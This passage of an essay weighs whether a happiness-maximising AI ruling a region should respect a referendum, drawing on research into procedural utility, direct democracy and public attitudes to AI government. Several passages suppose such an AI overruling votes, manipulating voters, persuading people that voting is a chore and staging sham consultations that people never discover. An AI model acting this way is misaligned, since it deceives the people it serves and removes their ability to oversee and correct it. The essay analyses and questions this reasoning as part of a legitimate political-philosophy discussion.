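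Somebody also has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Baum argues that the society's combined values cannot provide this standard, because manipulation changes those values. Elections face the same difficulty, since an AI that can change how people rate their lives can probably change how they vote, and would have a reason to if it needed voters to renew its mandate. But an election campaign has an opposing side with its own access to voters, and a legislature could fund that side. An AI that rules without elections has no opponent whose job is to tell people that it has changed their minds.

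## Whether having a say makes people happier

Elections can help expose bad policies and manipulation. They may also make people happier directly, because people like having a say in how they are governed. An AI that maximises happiness would then have a reason to leave decisions to people, even if it could choose better policies.

### What overruling people might cost

In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) describe several sources of procedural utility, the wellbeing people get from how decisions come about. People may like living under an institution, such as a democracy that treats them as equals. They may enjoy an activity for its own sake, as gamblers do. They also care how others treat them. In one study of domestic violence, accused people reoffended less often if the arresting officers had treated them respectfully.

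The totals of 120,000 WELLBYs for policy B and 50,000 for policy A assume that people feel the same about B however it comes into force. Suppose that when the AI imposes B on a region that voted for A, each of the million adults loses c points of satisfaction for a year. B is then worth

120,000 − 1,000,000c

which is less than 50,000 if c is above 0.07.

The loss each person would have to suffer also depends on who minds and for how long. If A won with 52% of the vote and only its supporters mind, each of these 520,000 people would have to lose about 0.13 points. If everybody minds for three years, a loss of 0.03 points per person each year is enough.

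Frey and Stutzer note that procedures that give people a say may also lower wellbeing, by tiring people or forcing them to decide. Some residents might be relieved to stop studying tax policy, which would count in B's favour.

### Satisfaction in the Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, give citizens different rights to propose laws and call referendums. For example, cantons differ in how many signatures campaigners need and how long they have to collect them. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored these rights from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest) and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents in the early 1990s.

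About 29% of residents gave the top answer, 10 out of 10. After adjusting for age, income, employment and other characteristics, Frey and Stutzer found that each extra point on the index was associated with a 2.8 percentage point increase in that share, about the same as moving from the lowest income group to the next. The corresponding difference between Geneva, which scored 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft, which scored 5.69, was 11 percentage points.

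People in cantons with strong direct democratic rights might be more satisfied because referendums lead to better policies. *Maximising Happiness?* (Frey and Stutzer, 1999) cites research that links direct democracy to less tax evasion and 5.4% higher output per person. An AI might provide good policies without votes, so its reason to hold votes depends on how much of the extra satisfaction comes from having a say.

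To find out, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but generally cannot vote. Their 2004 paper gives these average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Foreign residents | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |

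If better policies benefit citizens and foreigners equally, the extra 0.25 points citizens gain are procedural utility. That is more than three times the loss that would make B worse than A. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.51. When Frey and Stutzer adjusted for people's other characteristics, foreigners gained about a third as much from strong rights as citizens did. They concluded that about two-thirds of the citizens' benefit came from the process and one-third from its results.

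Frey and Stutzer found no sign that voting itself makes people happier. Residents were no more satisfied in cantons with high turnout or in cantons that held many votes. They suggest that people value the right to take part even if they rarely use it.

Even if the figure of 0.25 is right, it measures the effect of having stronger rather than weaker rights. People in Geneva had weak rights to call a referendum, but when they held one, no AI overruled the result. Overruling a single vote might hurt people less than having weaker rights, because they would keep their other votes, or more, because they would learn that those could be overruled too.

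### Language and foreigners

The cantons with strong rights are mostly German-speaking. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the rights index and the share of German speakers. Perhaps German-speaking Swiss people are more satisfied for other reasons, or just give higher scores.

When Frey and Stutzer adjusted for each canton's main language, the estimated effect of rights hardly changed. But Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and adjusted more carefully for language and religion. They found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they took language into account.

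Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter reached a similar result with a 2006 survey of 5,565 people. They tried 12 models with different adjustments for the cantons' language, religion and finances, and none showed that frequent votes substantially improved life satisfaction. Frequent votes seemed to make people more satisfied with how democracy works. But people who rated democracy one point higher rated their own lives only 0.08 points higher, and the influence could run in either direction. If satisfaction with democracy does cause that difference, overruling the referendum would have to lower everyone's rating of democracy by about 0.9 points out of 10 to reduce their life satisfaction by 0.07 points, and it might well do so.

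The comparison with foreigners may not fully answer the language objection. If German-speaking cantons are simply happier places, foreigners living there should be happier too. But German-speaking Swiss people may grow up with a habit of giving high scores that foreigners don't share.

The gap could also widen because citizens use their votes against foreigners. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner, 2019) studied Swiss municipalities that stopped holding popular votes on citizenship applications and let elected politicians decide. The naturalization rate rose by about 60%. Frey and Stutzer had to assume that cantons with strong rights did not treat foreigners worse than other cantons.

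The critics have not shown that procedural utility is zero. There are only 26 cantons, and rights correlate so closely with language that adjusting for language could remove a real effect along with a spurious one.

### Village votes in Indonesia

Choosing at random who gets a vote avoids these difficulties. *Happiness and public policy* describes an experiment by Benjamin Olken in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing development projects. In randomly chosen villages, everybody could vote on the projects, while in the others representatives decided. The projects turned out much the same, but villagers with a direct vote were far more satisfied with the choice, were more likely to think it fair, and expected to benefit more.

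This is stronger evidence that people care about the process, but it concerns their satisfaction with a project, not with their lives. It also gives a happiness-maximising AI only a limited reason to hold votes. If people like a project better when they have voted for it, the AI gains by asking them whenever it expects them to agree with it, but has less reason to ask when it expects them to choose A.

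### Democracies and autocracies

Democracy varies much more between countries than between Swiss cantons. Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2006), in *Is It Culture or Democracy?*, used a 1998 survey of about 26,000 people in 28 countries. In some earlier studies, the link between democracy and happiness disappeared after adjusting for national income. Dorn and colleagues adjusted for income, language and religion, and still found that people were happier in more democratic countries, especially where democracy was well established. One more point on a seven-point index of freedom raised a poor person's chance of being "very happy" about as much as an extra $7,000 a year did. But the index also covers civil liberties, such as the right to start a business, and an AI could protect those liberties while taking over policy.

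More recent studies have produced different results. *The impact of varieties of democracy on subjective well-being* covers 144 countries from 2005 to 2020 and reports that five kinds of democracy, including electoral and participatory democracy, each raise life satisfaction. It accounts for the possibility that satisfied countries are more likely to be democratic by using statistical patterns in the data instead of an outside event, such as a court ruling that changes who can vote. The result is therefore reliable only if the assumptions about those patterns are correct.

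*Democracy Does Cause Happiness* (Loriente, 2025) compares generations and survey years in more than 110 countries. People with more exposure to democracy were more satisfied with their lives and had higher incomes, better health and a stronger sense of freedom. If an AI could provide the income and health without elections, people would lose only part of this benefit.

*Impact of episodes of regime transformation on subjective well-being* examines 22 shifts towards autocracy and 18 towards democracy, using data from 166 countries from 2005 to 2021. Neither kind of shift had a clear and consistent effect on wellbeing.

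These results may be compatible. Democracy might make people happier slowly, or by making them richer, and the study of shifts could hide the second effect because it adjusted for national income. People might also get used to losing democracy, or be afraid to tell an interviewer that they are unhappy under a new autocrat. 40 shifts are also probably too few to reveal an effect as small as 0.07 points.

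Comparisons between countries also cannot isolate the value of having a say, because autocrats often imprison their opponents and enrich their friends as well as denying people a say. People governed by an AI that did neither might be happier than people in existing autocracies and still miss being able to vote.

### How people judge decisions by AI

In the 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 40% of Americans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. People who are tired of politicians can support that idea without having considered that an AI might reject something they voted for.

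People express more doubts when asked about particular uses of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr asked people to judge scenarios in which governments used AI for taxes, welfare or policing. Hearing that AI made government more efficient raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control. Both fell sharply when people heard that AI decisions could be hard to understand, challenge or reverse.

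*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found a similar reluctance in an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. People were less willing to join a public discussion if AI helped run it, and they expected such a discussion to be worse. Experience might change their minds, since people who tried the "Habermas Machine" slightly preferred its drafts to a human mediator's.

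People seem to mind an AI advising politicians less than an AI deciding alone. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge different ways of making decisions for the EU. Respondents rated decision-making by politicians alone and by politicians together with an AI about equally legitimate, in both process and results, and rated decision-making by an AI alone lower.

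None of this shows how people react when a decision goes against them. In a 2020 experiment by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, online workers learned whether an algorithm had judged them qualified for a special status. Approved workers rated the algorithm as fairer than rejected workers did, and the outcome affected ratings more than a warning that the algorithm was strongly biased against some groups. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), reports a similar pattern for public decisions made by humans. People's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they liked the result than on how officials had reached it.

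Explaining a decision can increase trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) with scenarios in which an algorithm contributed to refusing a visa or to suspecting someone of welfare fraud. Giving the reasons increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, but not consistently across the two scenarios.

If people mainly resent decisions that hurt them, the resentment over imposing B would come mostly from the 200,000 who lose from it. Each would have to lose another 0.35 points, on top of the original 0.2, before B became worse than A, which is a large drop for one overruled vote. But a gain of 0.2 points is easy to overlook, so many of the other 800,000 might still think the decision went against them.

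These experiments measure fairness, trust or control soon after people read about a decision, so they cannot be used to estimate c. Asking people how upset they would be may not work either, because they may overestimate how upset they would be, as the Texans whose candidate lost in 1994 did.

An AI could measure c by letting towns vote, overruling some of them at random, and comparing satisfaction in the two groups a year later. To detect a loss of 0.07 points, it would have to overrule the votes of roughly 140 towns and follow those of 140 others, on the same assumptions as a trial of B itself.

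### A vote worth £910

At HM Treasury's price, 0.07 WELLBYs are worth £910. If happiness is the only reason to respect the referendum, the AI should respect it if the average adult would lose more than 0.07 WELLBYs from being overruled, and impose B if the average loss would be smaller. On that basis, a larger gain from the imposed policy would justify overruling people who minded more. If some other policy were 300,000 WELLBYs better than the one people chose, the AI should impose it even if they each lost 0.25 points from being overruled.

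The protection also weakens if people adapt to having no say. Suppose the AI takes over all decisions, and people lose 0.1 points in the first year, 0.05 in the second, and half the previous year's loss each year after that, while its policies add 0.07 points a year more than the voters' would have. After two years, people have lost 0.15 points and gained 0.14. After three, they have lost 0.175 and gained 0.21, and the balance keeps improving. An AI maximizing total happiness over three or more years would accept the early losses. It could also shorten the bad period by persuading people that voting is a chore, and children who grew up under its rule might never miss having a vote.

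Procedural utility also does not support an equal vote for everyone. Suppose a region took the vote away from an unpopular minority of 50,000 adults, who each lost 0.3 points for a year, while the other 950,000 each gained 0.02 points from no longer sharing power with them. The minority would lose 15,000 WELLBYs and the majority would gain 19,000, so the total would rise by 4,000.

Defenders of self-government do not want to base their case on happiness, because they think people have a claim to equality and to freedom from domination whether or not these make them more satisfied. In *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (2009), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported that American women had become less happy since the 1970s even as their opportunities had grown, but few people would conclude that women should give up those opportunities.

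Procedural utility may also depend only on whether people feel they have a say. An AI could produce that feeling with votes on minor matters, or with consultations that never change its plans, as long as people did not find out.

*Happiness and public policy* uses procedural utility to argue against maximising happiness at all. It argues that maximisers treat citizens as "metric stations" that supply readings but have no part in decisions. Welfarists can accept the evidence without accepting that conclusion, because wellbeing that comes from having a say is still wellbeing. In their view, an AI that leaves it out has miscalculated total wellbeing.

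A welfarist AI that included c would have to guess its size. If it thought c was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.25, the average would be 0.125, and it would expect to do better by leaving A in place. If it thought the range was 0 to 0.1, the average would be 0.05, and it would impose B.
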